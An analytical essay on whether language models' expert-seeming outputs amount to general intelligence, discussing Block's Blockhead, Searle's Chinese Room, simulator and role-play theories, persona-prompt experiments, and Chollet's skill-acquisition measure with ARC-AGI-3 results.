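Some critics of thought experiments like Block's go further and hold that a program small enough to exist could pass a long test only if it had concepts and could learn and reason. That is plausible for a probing test, but the arithmetic alone doesn't establish it. Suppose a medical program has 300 rules, each of which prints one stock sentence if a particular finding is present and another if it is absent. Although the program is only a checklist, it has a distinct reply for each of 2^300 possible patients, or about 10^90, which is more than the number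 of atoms in the universe.

The checklist fails where one finding changes the meaning of another. A patient with low sodium needs different advice if they also have dark creases and high potassium than if they have just stopped taking steroid tablets. The programmers could add a rule for every pair of findings, about 45,000 rules, or for every three, about 4.5 million. But a model with billions of parameters has room for many narrow rules, and it might pass a long examination before a question included a combination that none of them covered.

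Block himself suggested a mixture of this kind. He described Joseph Weizenbaum's program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If a user typed that his father was afraid of everybody, the program might ask what else came to mind when he thought of his father. Block speculated that a modest number of stored trees and a bag of such tricks could do as well as most people, who get bored and ramble. Hand-made versions have done poorly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* reports that, at the end of the twentieth century, fairly unsubtle questions easily exposed every program entered for the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test competition. Those failures are weak evidence about language models, because training might find far more and better rules than any programmer could write.

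Millière and Buckner propose treating Block's machine, usually called "Blockhead", as the null hypothesis about a language model, the default explanation that evidence has to overturn. They borrow the method from comparative psychology, where researchers try to explain an animal's behavior by reflex or simple conditioning before considering anything more complex. Language models are too small to be literal Blockheads. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters, which could hold about 10^12 bits at 16 bits each. A table with ten choices at each token would have 10^12 entries after twelve tokens, enough to fill the model even at one bit per entry.

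A looser version of the hypothesis survives, in which the model resembles the student with the answer key. Millière and Buckner still conclude that language models are "more than mere Blockheads". They add that many empiricist philosophers, including Hume, have thought that flexible enough copying of abstract patterns from experience could be the basis of intelligence. If so, evidence that a model recombines what it has read would not show that it lacks intelligence.

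Block's own reasons also apply less well to a language model than to the table. He wrote that if engineers equipped a machine with mechanisms for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own and not theirs, just as ours is our own even if we owe it mainly to our parents' efforts. He thought the table lacked intelligence because its extremely simple processing lacks the "richness" that intelligence requires, though he admitted that he could not say much about what this richness is. A language model does learn, and it performs billions of calculations for each token. Someone who fully accepts psychologism would still need experiments on the models' internal mechanisms to find out whether those calculations are of the right kind.

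### The Chinese Room

In his 1980 paper "Minds, Brains, and Programs", the philosopher John Searle argued that running any program, even a rich and compact one, cannot be enough for understanding. He imagined himself in a closed room with a stock of Chinese characters, which to him are meaningless squiggles, and a book of rules in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the book tells him, by the shapes alone, which characters to pass back. His replies read like a native speaker's, but he says he still understands no Chinese. He argued that a computer running the same program does only what he does, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

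According to the systems reply, the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, book and notes, just as a person can understand English although none of their neurons does. The man is only one part of that system, roughly like the processor in a computer. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

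This answer assumes that if the man's head contained any understanding, he would know about it. That is doubtful, because people do much mental work that they can't observe, such as parsing the grammar of their own language. The virtual-mind reply goes further and assigns the understanding to someone other than the man. But the systems reply only identifies what would understand if anything did, and gives no independent reason to think that anything does. The case is also very far from anything we have experienced, so our intuitions about what such a process could or couldn't amount to are weak evidence. Someone who did the arithmetic of the largest Llama 2 by hand, at one step a second, would need more than 4,000 years for each token.

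Near the end of his paper, Block comes close to Searle's position. He describes a robot whose computer contains a full description of your psychological mechanisms, works out what you would say and makes the robot say it. Block thought the robot would simulate your thinking without thinking your thoughts. This is a much bolder claim than his claim about the table, because the robot's processing is complex. Shieber reports that Block later said the passage went too far.

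Searle's argument does not challenge the system's competence, because he stipulates that the replies are as good as a native speaker's. If the questions were medical, the patients would get the right treatment. At most, he could show that a system can have an expert's ability without an expert's understanding.

### Storms, sums and advice

Searle also pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody drenched, and asked why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand. A common reply is that simulating some activities amounts to doing them. If a computer simulates a clerk adding 27 and 35, it gets 62, and a proof by a simulated mathematician is a proof if every step follows. Searle could still insist that the computer doesn't understand numbers, but an accountant could still use the total.

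Expert advice is mostly like the sum. "Test her morning cortisol" is the same advice whether it comes from a consultant or a computer, and it leads to the same blood test. Unlike a sum, the advice is right only if it fits the facts about the patient. If she takes steroid tablets and nobody mentions them, the simulated consultant and the real one may both go wrong, but the real one might see the packet in her handbag. Patients also rely partly on the fact that a real consultant can be struck off for negligence.

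Bodily skill is more like the storm, because simulating it doesn't produce its physical effects. A computer model of a surgeon stitching a wound doesn't close the wound, and neither does a language model's correct description of each stitch, though the description may be useful to a student. If engineers connect a model to a robot arm and the stitches hold, the machine has closed the wound, not simulated closing it. To do this, it has to sense the tension in the thread and correct its movements within a fraction of a second, and surgeons have written down very little of how they do this. A model's success in giving surgical advice is therefore poor evidence that it could operate.

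Shieber describes the wider disagreement in terms of what people can fake. A boy can fake a cold to stay away from school, because having a cold depends on a germ and not on coughing. But it would be silly to say that someone who spoke perfect Italian to you for an hour was faking his fluency. People who reject Turing's test think intelligence is like having a cold, while people who accept the test think intelligence is like fluency in Italian. Skill in diagnosis, shown over many unfamiliar cases, seems to be like fluency. Being a doctor is more like having a cold, because someone without the training or the licence is not a doctor, however good their diagnoses.

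### Behaving as if one knew the law

Salvaggio (2026) gives a current version of this view in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, a response to a commentary in *Nature* that declared AGI already here. He says that when a language model passes the bar exam, which Americans take to qualify as lawyers, we should conclude only that it "behaves as if it knows the law", because saying that it knows the law infers something more. Salvaggio thinks of intelligence as an inner state that makes discernment possible, an impulse to raise and resolve doubts in order to weigh evidence.

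Salvaggio also says that current systems don't behave as if they knew the law in some ways that matter in practice, such as valuing truth. This complaint is about behaviour, so even a firm believer in behavioural tests could accept it. One could check it by counting how often a model cites cases that don't exist. The "as if" is a separate point, because he would presumably keep it even if the citations were perfect.

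Salvaggio calls his target functionalism, and describes it as the assumption that a machine that consistently behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent. Philosophers would usually call that behaviourism. Functionalism, as Block uses the word, defines mental states by their causal roles, including their effects on one another. A functionalist can therefore agree that the lookup table is not intelligent, since nothing in it has the causal role of a belief or a doubt. For a model that passes the bar exam, a functionalist would ask whether some state of the model does what knowledge of a statute does in a lawyer. That state should come into play whenever the statute is relevant, combine with the facts of the case, and change if the legislature repeals the statute. If it does, a functionalist would see no reason to say that the model only behaves as if it knew the statute.

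Salvaggio also argues that the functionalist test is circular. Engineers design language models to produce the signs that functionalists look for, so he thinks those signs can't be evidence of intelligence. This is a good objection when developers have trained the model on the test. It is much weaker when the model succeeds on unfamiliar cases, because building something to meet a standard doesn't make its success fake. Engineers also design aircraft to pass flight tests, and the aircraft that pass can really fly.

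Salvaggio makes a partial exception for programming. Code either runs or fails, so a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. A functionalist can reply that much expertise is testable in the same way, since a tax calculation can be checked for errors, a cited judgment can be looked up, and the cortisol test can confirm the diagnosis or rule it out. The results often arrive late and are harder to interpret than a program crash, but that only makes the expertise harder to measure.

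The exception does not cover everything people do with words. Salvaggio asks how well a model would have to function to behave as if it had felt a police baton in its back. Some descriptions of behaviour already include its cause. Block notes elsewhere that the motions of throwing could be a dance to get the ants off if they had a different mental cause. Testimony is similar, since a perfectly worded account of a beating is worthless as evidence if nobody was beaten. Psychologism is plainly true of testimony but much less plausible for a tax calculation, which is closer to most of what clients pay experts for.

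## The view that the expertise belongs to a character the model plays

The third view holds that a simulated expert, such as an endocrinologist who recommends a cortisol test, is a character who exists only in the text. The same is true of the speaker when a language model writes a first-person account of a police beating. On this view, the model that produces the character's words is separate from the character and need not be intelligent in the way the character seems to be.

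Two writers who share the pseudonym janus set out this view in "Simulators", a 2022 essay on LessWrong. They proposed that a base model is a rule for how text develops, much as the laws of physics are a rule for how the world develops. The prompt sets up a situation, and applying the rule repeatedly plays it out. The characters who appear, which janus called simulacra, can have goals and beliefs that the rule itself lacks. janus had spent many hours with GPT-3, an OpenAI base model, and thought that none of the usual descriptions of an AI fitted it. It did not pursue a goal of its own, since it would continue a story towards the hero's defeat as readily as towards his victory. It did not aim at true answers either, because a false answer is sometimes the likeliest continuation.

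janus illustrated the distinction with an exam. If a student fails chemistry, nobody concludes that the laws of physics have not mastered the course, although those laws governed every stroke of the student's pen. The student at the next desk may pass under the same laws. Similarly, a wrong diagnosis from one simulated doctor does not show that the model could not have produced the right one through another. The question of whether the model is intelligent therefore splits in two. One can ask how good the model is at continuing text of every kind, or how good a particular character is, and the second question has a different answer for each character.

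The comparison fails in one important way, as janus pointed out in the comments. A student's knowledge is in the student's brain, which is part of the world that physics acts on. A simulated endocrinologist begins as a prompt of a dozen words, too few to contain what a doctor knows about cortisol. That knowledge has to be in the model's parameters, so a character may be stupid simply because the model is weak. It is therefore hard to say that the expertise belongs to the character instead of the model. The abilities seem to come from training, while the character determines which ones the model uses.

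### Characters in superposition

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) presented the idea to a wider audience. The paper is not independent support, because janus later described it as a restatement of "Simulators". A company can turn a base model into a chatbot by starting each conversation with a passage, hidden from the user, that describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue. The model then continues with what such an assistant would plausibly write. In the simplest description, the chatbot plays that one character.

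An actor with a script knows in advance whom he is playing. A model has only the text so far, which usually fits many characters. Shanahan and colleagues therefore prefer a comparison with improvised theatre. They describe the model as maintaining a superposition, by which they mean a probability distribution over all the characters consistent with the conversation up to that point. In an idealised form:

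P(next token) = sum over characters of P(character, given the text so far) × P(next token, if that character is writing)

Suppose a note about a tired patient has a 20 percent chance of coming from an endocrinologist, a 30 percent chance of coming from a general practitioner and a 50 percent chance of coming from an anxious patient. The next word is "hypocortisolism". Endocrinologists use it at such a point once in 100 times, general practitioners once in 1,000 and patients once in 100,000. Multiplying each writer's starting probability by how often they use the word, then rescaling the results to add up to 100 percent, gives 87 percent for the endocrinologist, 13 percent for the general practitioner and 0.2 percent for the patient. After this one word, the rest of the note will probably read like an endocrinologist's.

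The game of 20 questions can test whether a chatbot settles on an object at the start. The chatbot is asked to think of an object, and the user tries to work out what it is from yes-or-no answers. If the user gives up, asks what the object was, and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well. This could not happen if it had already settled on one. Shanahan and colleagues mention an easy remedy, which is to have the model first write the object down in hidden text. Current systems that produce long working before they answer could record the object there.

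A doctor could try the same thing on a simulated consultant. Suppose the consultant has asked whether the patient's skin has darkened, and the doctor asks which disease prompted the question. One reply might name Addison's disease, and a regenerated reply might name iron overload, which also darkens the skin. That would be good evidence that the character had no particular disease in mind when it asked, but much weaker evidence against the model's competence. Once blood tests point clearly to one disease, every competent consultant who fits the conversation should name it, so the regenerated answers should agree. If they still vary, the doctor has reason to doubt the model's competence.

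Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether anything inside the model corresponds to a character. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) goes further, arguing that models sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions because this helps to predict the next word. For example, a doctor who wrongly believes that a patient is still taking steroid tablets will write later sentences that follow from the mistake, and a model that keeps track of the belief will predict those sentences better. The claim is modest, since it concerns only what models sometimes do, and the paper also gives examples of conspicuous failure, including one in which the narrator "never ate grilled cheese before my mother died". But the claim gives researchers a reason to look inside a model for a record of the character's beliefs that is separate from whatever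 the model would otherwise treat as true.

### A mind that is not the machine

Philosophers replying to Searle's Chinese Room had already distinguished a mind from the machine that runs it. Marvin Minsky suggested the virtual-mind reply in 1980, and David Cole later developed it. They held that running a program might create a mind that is neither the computer nor the man who carries out the program by hand. That mind might understand Chinese even though the man does not.

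Cole imagined a program that answers questions in Chinese and Korean. The Chinese and Korean answers express different memories and opinions, and each answerer denies knowing the other's language. If the answers are evidence of any understanding, they seem to be evidence of two minds. A single mind can't both know Korean and not know it, so the two answerers can't be the same mind, and neither of them can be the system that produces both.

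Language models are fairly similar to Cole's program. A model can write as an endocrinologist who claims to know nothing about tax under one prompt, and as a tax lawyer who has never heard of cortisol under another. By Cole's reasoning, if these characters have minds at all, they are two separate minds, both distinct from the model.

This argument is more persuasive about minds than about competence. A spy who insists that she speaks no Korean may still speak it well, and nobody would treat her cover identity as a separate person who lacks the skill. The tax lawyer's ignorance of cortisol similarly lasts only until the user changes the prompt. Separate memories and opinions might be a reason to count two minds, but they aren't a reason to count two sets of abilities when the same parameters produce both. Like the systems reply, the virtual-mind reply gives no positive reason to think that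 anyone in the room understands Chinese.

Shanahan and colleagues would not go as far as Cole. They say that a character can appear to have beliefs and goals when the role play is convincing, but that the underlying model has none, "not even simulated versions". So people who attribute the expertise to a character can still disagree about whether that character is a real mind or there is no mind at all. Only in Cole's version could the character have general intelligence in Block's sense, which requires thought or reason.

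### When the character and the model come apart

A model can have an ability that the character it plays lacks. For example, a user could ask a model to diagnose the woman with darkened palms as a physician in 1800 would. Thomas Addison had not yet described Addison's disease, so a faithful character would have to miss it, although the same model identifies it immediately when given a modern prompt.

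A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the model lacks the knowledge or is playing a character who lacks it. To find out, one has to change the character and ask again. Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. Asked for the current champions, it names France, who won in 2018. They compare this to playing a knowledgeable person speaking from the standpoint of 2018. But no other prompt would help here, because the model's training text contained no later result.

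Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, effectively ran this test on a large scale. They asked ChatGPT to describe each of 196 kinds of car in 45 words, as a person of a given age would, and removed the car's name from the description. A separate program that scores how well a text fits a picture then matched photographs of cars to the descriptions. It chose correctly about 4 percent of the time with descriptions by a two-year-old character and 54.9 percent of the time with descriptions by a twenty-year-old character. ChatGPT's parameters were the same in both conditions, so it had the information about the cars throughout and left it out when playing the younger character.

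Salewski and colleagues found a similar pattern when Vicuna, a model with 13 billion parameters, played a game with two slot machines whose average payouts it had to discover in ten turns. Its winnings rose with the age of the character it played up to 20 and showed no significant change between 20 and 60. Up to age 20, older characters were also less inclined to try the uncertain machine and more inclined to play the one that had paid better, which is roughly how adults differ from children in psychological experiments. Salewski and colleagues did not claim that the models reproduce children's language faithfully. A model might just have learned that small children do badly at such tasks.

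In the opposite case, the character is supposed to be cleverer than the model. A prompt can introduce the greatest endocrinologist who ever lived, but it adds nothing to the model's parameters, so the character's answers can be no better than the model can produce. They may be worse, because such praise is probably more common in advertisements and fiction than in good case reports, and a base model might continue in the style of an advertisement. "Simulators" stated this gap between a model's ability and its characters' skill as a general thesis about prediction.

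A character's success is stronger evidence about the model's abilities than a character's failure. If any character reliably solves a type of problem, the model has the ability to solve it, even if other characters fail. janus reported that fifteen minutes of adjusting the prompt almost always got better results from GPT-3, and that an hour would get better ones still. One failed test is therefore not enough to show that a model can't do something. But nobody can try every prompt, so this argument could be used to excuse any failure. If a serious search for a better prompt also fails, the model probably lacks the ability.

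### Whether the distinction explains anything

Several readers of "Simulators" thought it only renamed the problem. One complained that it explains why GPT-4 wrote something by saying that GPT-4 was simulating someone who would say that. The same reader saw strong evidence against the theory in the fact that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fail to learn that B is A, since clever beings inside the model would presumably remember the reversed fact. Another reader answered that people have the same trouble with foreign vocabulary, because they recall a word's meaning more easily than they recall the word for a given meaning. Others said the essay had never claimed there were any beings inside the model.

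A more detailed objection concerned the word "simulation". A weather simulation works by stepping the atmosphere forward through time, and this critic saw no reason to think that a language model does anything similar with a human mind. He compared the model to an actor. Someone playing a historical figure thinks about the period, notices which scenes will be hard, and may solve a problem with modern knowledge before putting the solution into the character's words. Very little of that is simulation. He also observed that current models know more than any living person, so no real writer corresponds to their text. And he had seen people use the theory to predict that models could not become superhuman at certain tasks, because they only simulated people, when models had since become superhuman at some of them. (Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that a predictor may have to exceed those it predicts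 points the same way.)

Defenders replied that the essay describes the text, not the inside of the model. Each step of the simulation adds one token, moving the document forward through time. They thought this description was useful for guessing what a base model will write next, because one can ask what sort of real document the text so far most probably comes from, and then continue that document. The critic accepted that this works reasonably well but said it does little more than restate how the model was trained. janus wrote that most of the essay's points were obvious and uncontroversial, and that people who found it controversial had mostly misread it. janus thought the essay was useful because it pointed these things out to people who had not noticed them and gave words to those who struggled to express them.

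That is a reasonable defence of the essay, but it weakens the case for placing the expertise in the character. If simulator theory doesn't cover what happens inside the model, it can't rule out the critic's actor, who solves the problem with his own knowledge and then speaks in someone else's voice. Both accounts fit the same text. The theory is still a very good reason not to judge a model by one character, but it is a poor guide to where the ability comes from.

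### Telling a model that it is an expert

If the character a model plays determines which abilities it uses, then asking it to play an expert should sometimes improve its answers. Salewski and colleagues tested this with Vicuna on multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level. They began each prompt with "If you were a", followed by a description of a person, and asked which of four answers the model would choose. The person could be an expert in the subject itself, such as high-school computer science, in another subject from the same broad field, or in a different field. For comparison, they also used four neutral descriptions, such as "student" and "average person". They repeated the test with six different phrasings of the prompt.

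In all four broad fields, experts in the subject did best, followed by experts from the same field and then experts from other fields. The differences were much less clear in subjects where the model performed very poorly. In high-school macroeconomics, for example, the macroeconomics expert did little better than chance, because the model had little ability for any character to draw on.

In a version of the photograph experiment, ChatGPT described 200 species of bird and the cars while playing an ornithologist and a car mechanic. In each field, the expert's descriptions were about twice as useful as the other character's, partly because they included more of the details that distinguish one bird or car from another. The characters' race and sex also made a difference. ChatGPT described both birds and cars better as a white person than as a black person, while Vicuna described cars better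 as a black person. Race has nothing to do with knowing about cars, so the characters seem to follow what the training text associates with a kind of speaker, including its prejudices. A hospital that asked a model to play a consultant might get some of those associations along with the medical knowledge.

These experiments compare characters with one another. Even the neutral prompts on the exams asked the model to play someone, and "average person" does little to encourage good answers. If the model describes birds badly when playing a mechanic, that may show that the wrong character hides an ability, but not that the right character improves on what the model would have written without one.

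Later tests suggest that expert prompts often add nothing. In 2025, researchers at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania gave six newer models very difficult multiple-choice questions in subjects including science, engineering and law. Telling a model that it was an expert in the subject made no significant difference to accuracy for five of the six. Telling it that it was a layperson, a young child or a toddler generally made it less accurate. Some evidence also suggests that expert prompts can make an answer suit the user better but less correct, and that the effect depends on the task.

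Post-training is a plausible reason for the change. A base model has to infer from the prompt whether an expert is writing, and an early assistant like Vicuna may still have depended on such hints. Companies have since trained their assistants heavily to answer correctly, so the default character may already be about as expert as the model can make it. Asking the assistant to play a professor would then improve its answers little, though asking it to play a toddler still makes them worse. If this is right, users of current assistants mostly consult one character with wide knowledge, and the idea of a separate specialist for every prompt fits base models much better.

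### Several voices in one chain of reasoning

Training by reward may have moved some of the variety into the model's written reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained by reward to write out long reasoning before they answer, and to ordinary assistants built from the same base models. Another language model then marked where all the models' reasoning resembled a conversation.

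Allowing for the length of the working, DeepSeek-R1 was 34.5 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to pose a question and answer it, and 21.3 points more likely to shift to another perspective. The gaps for QwQ-32B were 45.9 and 37.8 points. These exchanges were more common on harder problems. In the working on one chemistry problem, the judging model identified five voices, including a sceptic who rechecked the assumptions and someone who recalled similar reactions. The ordinary assistant's working on the same problem had one voice, which never corrected itself and reached the wrong answer.

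These voices may not be different characters. Kim and colleagues checked the judging model on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the real numbers (0.86, where 1 is perfect), and with two speakers it assigned 82 percent of the words to the right one. This shows that the model can usually tell several people apart, but not that it can recognise one person arguing with herself. If an endocrinologist wrote "wait, that doesn't explain the potassium" while working through a case, the model might count her as two people.

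They also tested whether the conversational style helps. They used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break the internal activity of a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters and trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1, into 32,768 features. One feature tends to be active on expressions of surprise or realisation, such as "Oh!", and about two thirds of its activity occurs in conversations. The researchers artificially strengthened it while the model played Countdown, a game where the player must reach a target number by arithmetic. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy on 1,024 such problems rose from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, and it fell from 27.1 to 23.8 percent when they pushed the feature the other way.

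That is a large effect from one feature, and it is evidence of causation, not just correlation. But randomly chosen conversational features improved accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than non-conversational ones. Strengthening the surprise feature also made the model check its steps and abandon failed attempts more often. Much of the benefit may therefore come from noticing mistakes, which sounds like conversation because people usually say "Oh!" to each other. Kim and colleagues estimated that the direct effect was larger than the effect through checking and similar habits, but that estimate depends on how well the judging model measured those habits.

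In a last experiment, the researchers trained small base models by reward, counting only correct answers and the required layout. The models began to question themselves and change perspective, although they weren't rewarded for it. Models first trained on example conversations also improved faster early on than models first trained on monologues. So training by examples narrows the range of characters a user meets, but training by reward seems to favour reasoning from several points of view. Together, they may replace the many writers a base model can imitate with a single assistant that can disagree with its own reasoning.

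### One general intelligence or many partial ones

Shanahan and colleagues write that the simulator's capacity is "at least the sum" of the capacities of its characters. If a model can produce a competent character for every profession, then one system can do the work of every profession, however many characters it takes. If AGI is defined by the range of work a system can do, it doesn't matter that the endocrinologist and the tax lawyer never appear in the same conversation.

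But many real problems need both at once. Suppose an employer has dismissed the woman with Addison's disease for taking too much sick leave. Under British equality law, whether her illness counts as a disability can depend on how she would fare without her tablets, which is a medical question. A simulated lawyer who knew no medicine might think she is well because she feels well on treatment, while a simulated endocrinologist would know that she could die without it but might not know that this matters to her claim. She could get bad advice even if each answered every question in their own field correctly. In the sense that matters for such work, a set of simulated experts is one general intelligence only if each can draw on what the others know when it is needed, without relying on the user to know what to ask.

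One participant in the discussion of "Simulators" remarked that it is hard to get a base model to combine kinds of knowledge that no single human writer tends to combine, such as in a rap about the benefits of blood donation that also reasons carefully about the evidence. The usual remedy is a prompt that introduces a writer with all the necessary abilities. The model has the knowledge, but a character modelled on ordinary people shows only the combinations that ordinary people have. This difficulty is the best evidence for the "many partial ones" answer, but it applies mainly to base models, which few members of the public now use.

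For post-trained systems, the evidence points more towards one character. A single assistant character answers questions in nearly every field, and expert prompts seem to add little to its accuracy. Kim and colleagues also found that the voices in the reasoning models' working drew on a wider range of expertise than the single voice of the ordinary assistants, and that the working more often brought conflicting views together. The dismissed woman needs this kind of exchange between her doctor and her lawyer. However, the problems came from standard tests, most of which stay within one subject, so the experiment does not show how well the models would handle her case. A direct test would give the assistant cases where the decisive fact belongs to a field nobody has mentioned, and compare its answers with those of a lawyer and a doctor working together.

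How much unity general intelligence requires is partly a matter of definition. A hospital can treat more diseases than any of its doctors, provided they refer patients and read each other's notes, though it has no mind of its own. People who want AGI to be a single agent with lasting beliefs and aims won't accept a hospital, or a model that can switch characters when the user asks. Others care only whether the system can do the work. Some forecasting questions avoid part of the dispute by requiring one unified system. Shanahan and colleagues deny that the model has any aims, but they concede that the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look moot once the character can send emails.

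## The view that expert skill is not general intelligence

Suppose an assistant handles the dismissed woman's case well and does equally well in every established profession. On the fourth view, it might still lack general intelligence, because no collection of existing skills guarantees that a system can readily learn new ones.

The best-known version of this view comes from the AI researcher François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet argued that we can safely infer that a strong human chess player is intelligent. Nobody is born knowing chess, so the player must have learned it with a general ability that would have worked for many other things. We can't infer the same of a chess program, because its engineers may have written the knowledge in or trained it on millions of practice games. Chollet wrote that experimenters can "buy" any level of skill with unlimited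 data or built-in knowledge, which hides how badly the system might do at other tasks. He credited the intelligence to the researchers who made the program, much as Block credited a stored pun to the programmer who thought of it.

This view answers the complaint that it is arbitrary to demand more of a machine than of a person. A consultant who diagnoses Addison's disease could probably have learned tax law instead, but the same diagnosis from a model that has read thousands of such cases is much weaker evidence that the model could learn something else. Chollet concluded that skill at a task does not by itself demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range.

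The view is a weaker objection to a perfect simulation. A judge who can pose any case could also teach the system a new card game and watch how quickly it improves. A perfect simulation of an endocrinologist would learn the game about as fast as an endocrinologist, so anything that passed Harnad's lifelong test would presumably satisfy Chollet too. The disagreement is about less perfect systems, which might match experts on everything experts have written about but still be slow to learn anything else.

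### Skill per unit of experience

Chollet's measure, in simplified form, is:

intelligence = average over a stated range of tasks of [skill reached × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)]

Prior knowledge is the relevant information the system had before starting the task, and experience is what it encountered while learning. Generalising is difficult when the test differs greatly from the practice. Anyone reporting a value has to state the range of tasks, because a high value for board games is not evidence of a high value for medicine. Chollet defined these quantities with algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Nobody can calculate that length exactly for a real system, so in practice people count something simpler, such as hours of practice or moves in a game.

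*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) puts the idea more briefly, as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed to acquire them. On this definition, general intelligence is a matter of degree. ARC Prize, a foundation Chollet co-founded to run tests based on his ideas, sets a threshold by defining AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

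Bouchard (2025), in *Frozen skills aren't general intelligence*, gives figures that show how the measure works. AlphaStar, a program from DeepMind, reached the Grandmaster league of the strategy video game StarCraft II. It first learned from a large collection of human games and then, by Bouchard's account, played against itself for 60,000 years of game time. For the human professional, Bouchard deliberately overestimated, assuming 16 hours of play a day from birth to the age of 35, or about 23 years in all. If both reach a skill of 1, and we ignore prior knowledge and treat the difficulty as equal, the calculation is:

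human: 1 / 23 = 0.043 per year of practice

AlphaStar: 1 / 60,000 = 0.000017 per year of practice

The human is about 2,600 times as efficient, but that figure leaves out prior knowledge, which belongs in the calculation. If a person's inborn ability to see objects and anticipate opponents were worth 1,000 years of StarCraft practice, the human's total would be 1,023 years and the advantage would shrink to a factor of about 59. If that ability were worth roughly 60,000 years, the advantage would disappear. Nobody knows the right number, so the comparison is good evidence about how much practice is needed but much weaker evidence about intelligence as Chollet defines it.

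*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written partly as a dialogue, also raises a more basic doubt about the definition. It accepts that learning efficiently is a manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. This seems right, because someone who learns slowly but reaches a deep understanding of a subject is not obviously less intelligent than a quick learner who stops at competence.

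### Learning from what happens

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward), made a related criticism in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, arguing that a language model learns what a person would say in a situation rather than what would happen there. A doctor who prescribes hydrocortisone expects the patient's blood pressure to rise. If it doesn't, she is surprised and changes her mind about this patient, and perhaps about the next one. A base model that writes the same prescription has only predicted the next words of a note, and it receives no information about what happened to the patient.

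Patel suggested that imitation might at least be a good starting point for learning from experience later. Sutton disagreed, arguing that without a goal, no action can be better or worse than another, and a system has nothing to check its supposed knowledge against.

Sutton's objection is a strong one against calling a base model intelligent. It is weaker against current assistants, because training by reward exposes a model to consequences of its output, such as a program that crashes, and can take it beyond imitation. But these consequences are narrower than those a doctor faces, and they normally stop changing the model's parameters when training ends. Sutton may also underrate what people learn from words, since medical students know a good deal about adrenal crisis before they see a case.

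Bouchard's essay is mainly about what happens after training ends. AlphaStar's parameters were fixed after training, while its opponents kept learning. Some leading players have conjectured that its win rate levelled off because there are only about 1,000 Grandmasters worldwide, so the same people played it repeatedly and found its weaknesses. Bouchard thinks that five games in one sitting favour the machine and that a hundred games over a month would favour the human. When we say that a person has a skill, we usually imply that they could adjust if circumstances changed. Bouchard complains that people drop this condition when they list what an AI system can do.

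Bouchard argues that for many occupations developers can't make up for slow learning with more data, the usual response, because the data does not exist. For example, there are almost no recordings of psychotherapy sessions because of privacy, which professors already find an obstacle when they teach human students. A system that needs thousands of times as much material as a student does has little chance of learning the job from recordings. Bouchard also cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that scaling up the reward training of language models by as much again would take about five times the electricity the world generates in a year. Bouchard put the probability of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000.

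The story about the Grandmasters is anecdotal, as Bouchard says, and AlphaStar could play only one game. Another of Bouchard's arguments now looks weak. In November 2025, Bouchard wrote that no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific or academic field, and took this as a sign that models barely generalise. By July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had credited the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. Bouchard's point about adapting over weeks or months doesn't depend on whether models have produced novel ideas.

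### A game without instructions

Chollet published a test along with his definition. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. He tried to make the puzzles depend only on knowledge close to what people are born with, such as a basic grasp of objects and numbers, so that a system could not raise its score by training on more text.

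The third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), replaced the grids with games. According to ARC Prize (2026), designers made hundreds of games by hand, with thousands of levels, and gave the player no instructions, rules or stated goal. A player has to try the controls, notice what each one does, work out what counts as winning, and apply what it has learned to harder levels. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games use no language and require no outside knowledge, so having read every medical textbook should not help a system play them.

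ARC Prize measured human performance by testing about 500 members of the public, without selecting for puzzle skill. It paid them $115 for a 90-minute session, in which they attempted about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. The median excludes people who gave up, so the baseline is somewhat more demanding than the performance of a typical member of the public. The claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games means only that people have solved every game, not that any one person could solve them all.

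When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, ARC Prize reported a score of 0.26 percent for frontier AI, and an April revision of the paper put the best system at about 0.5 percent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent for OpenAI's new model on games the public cannot play.

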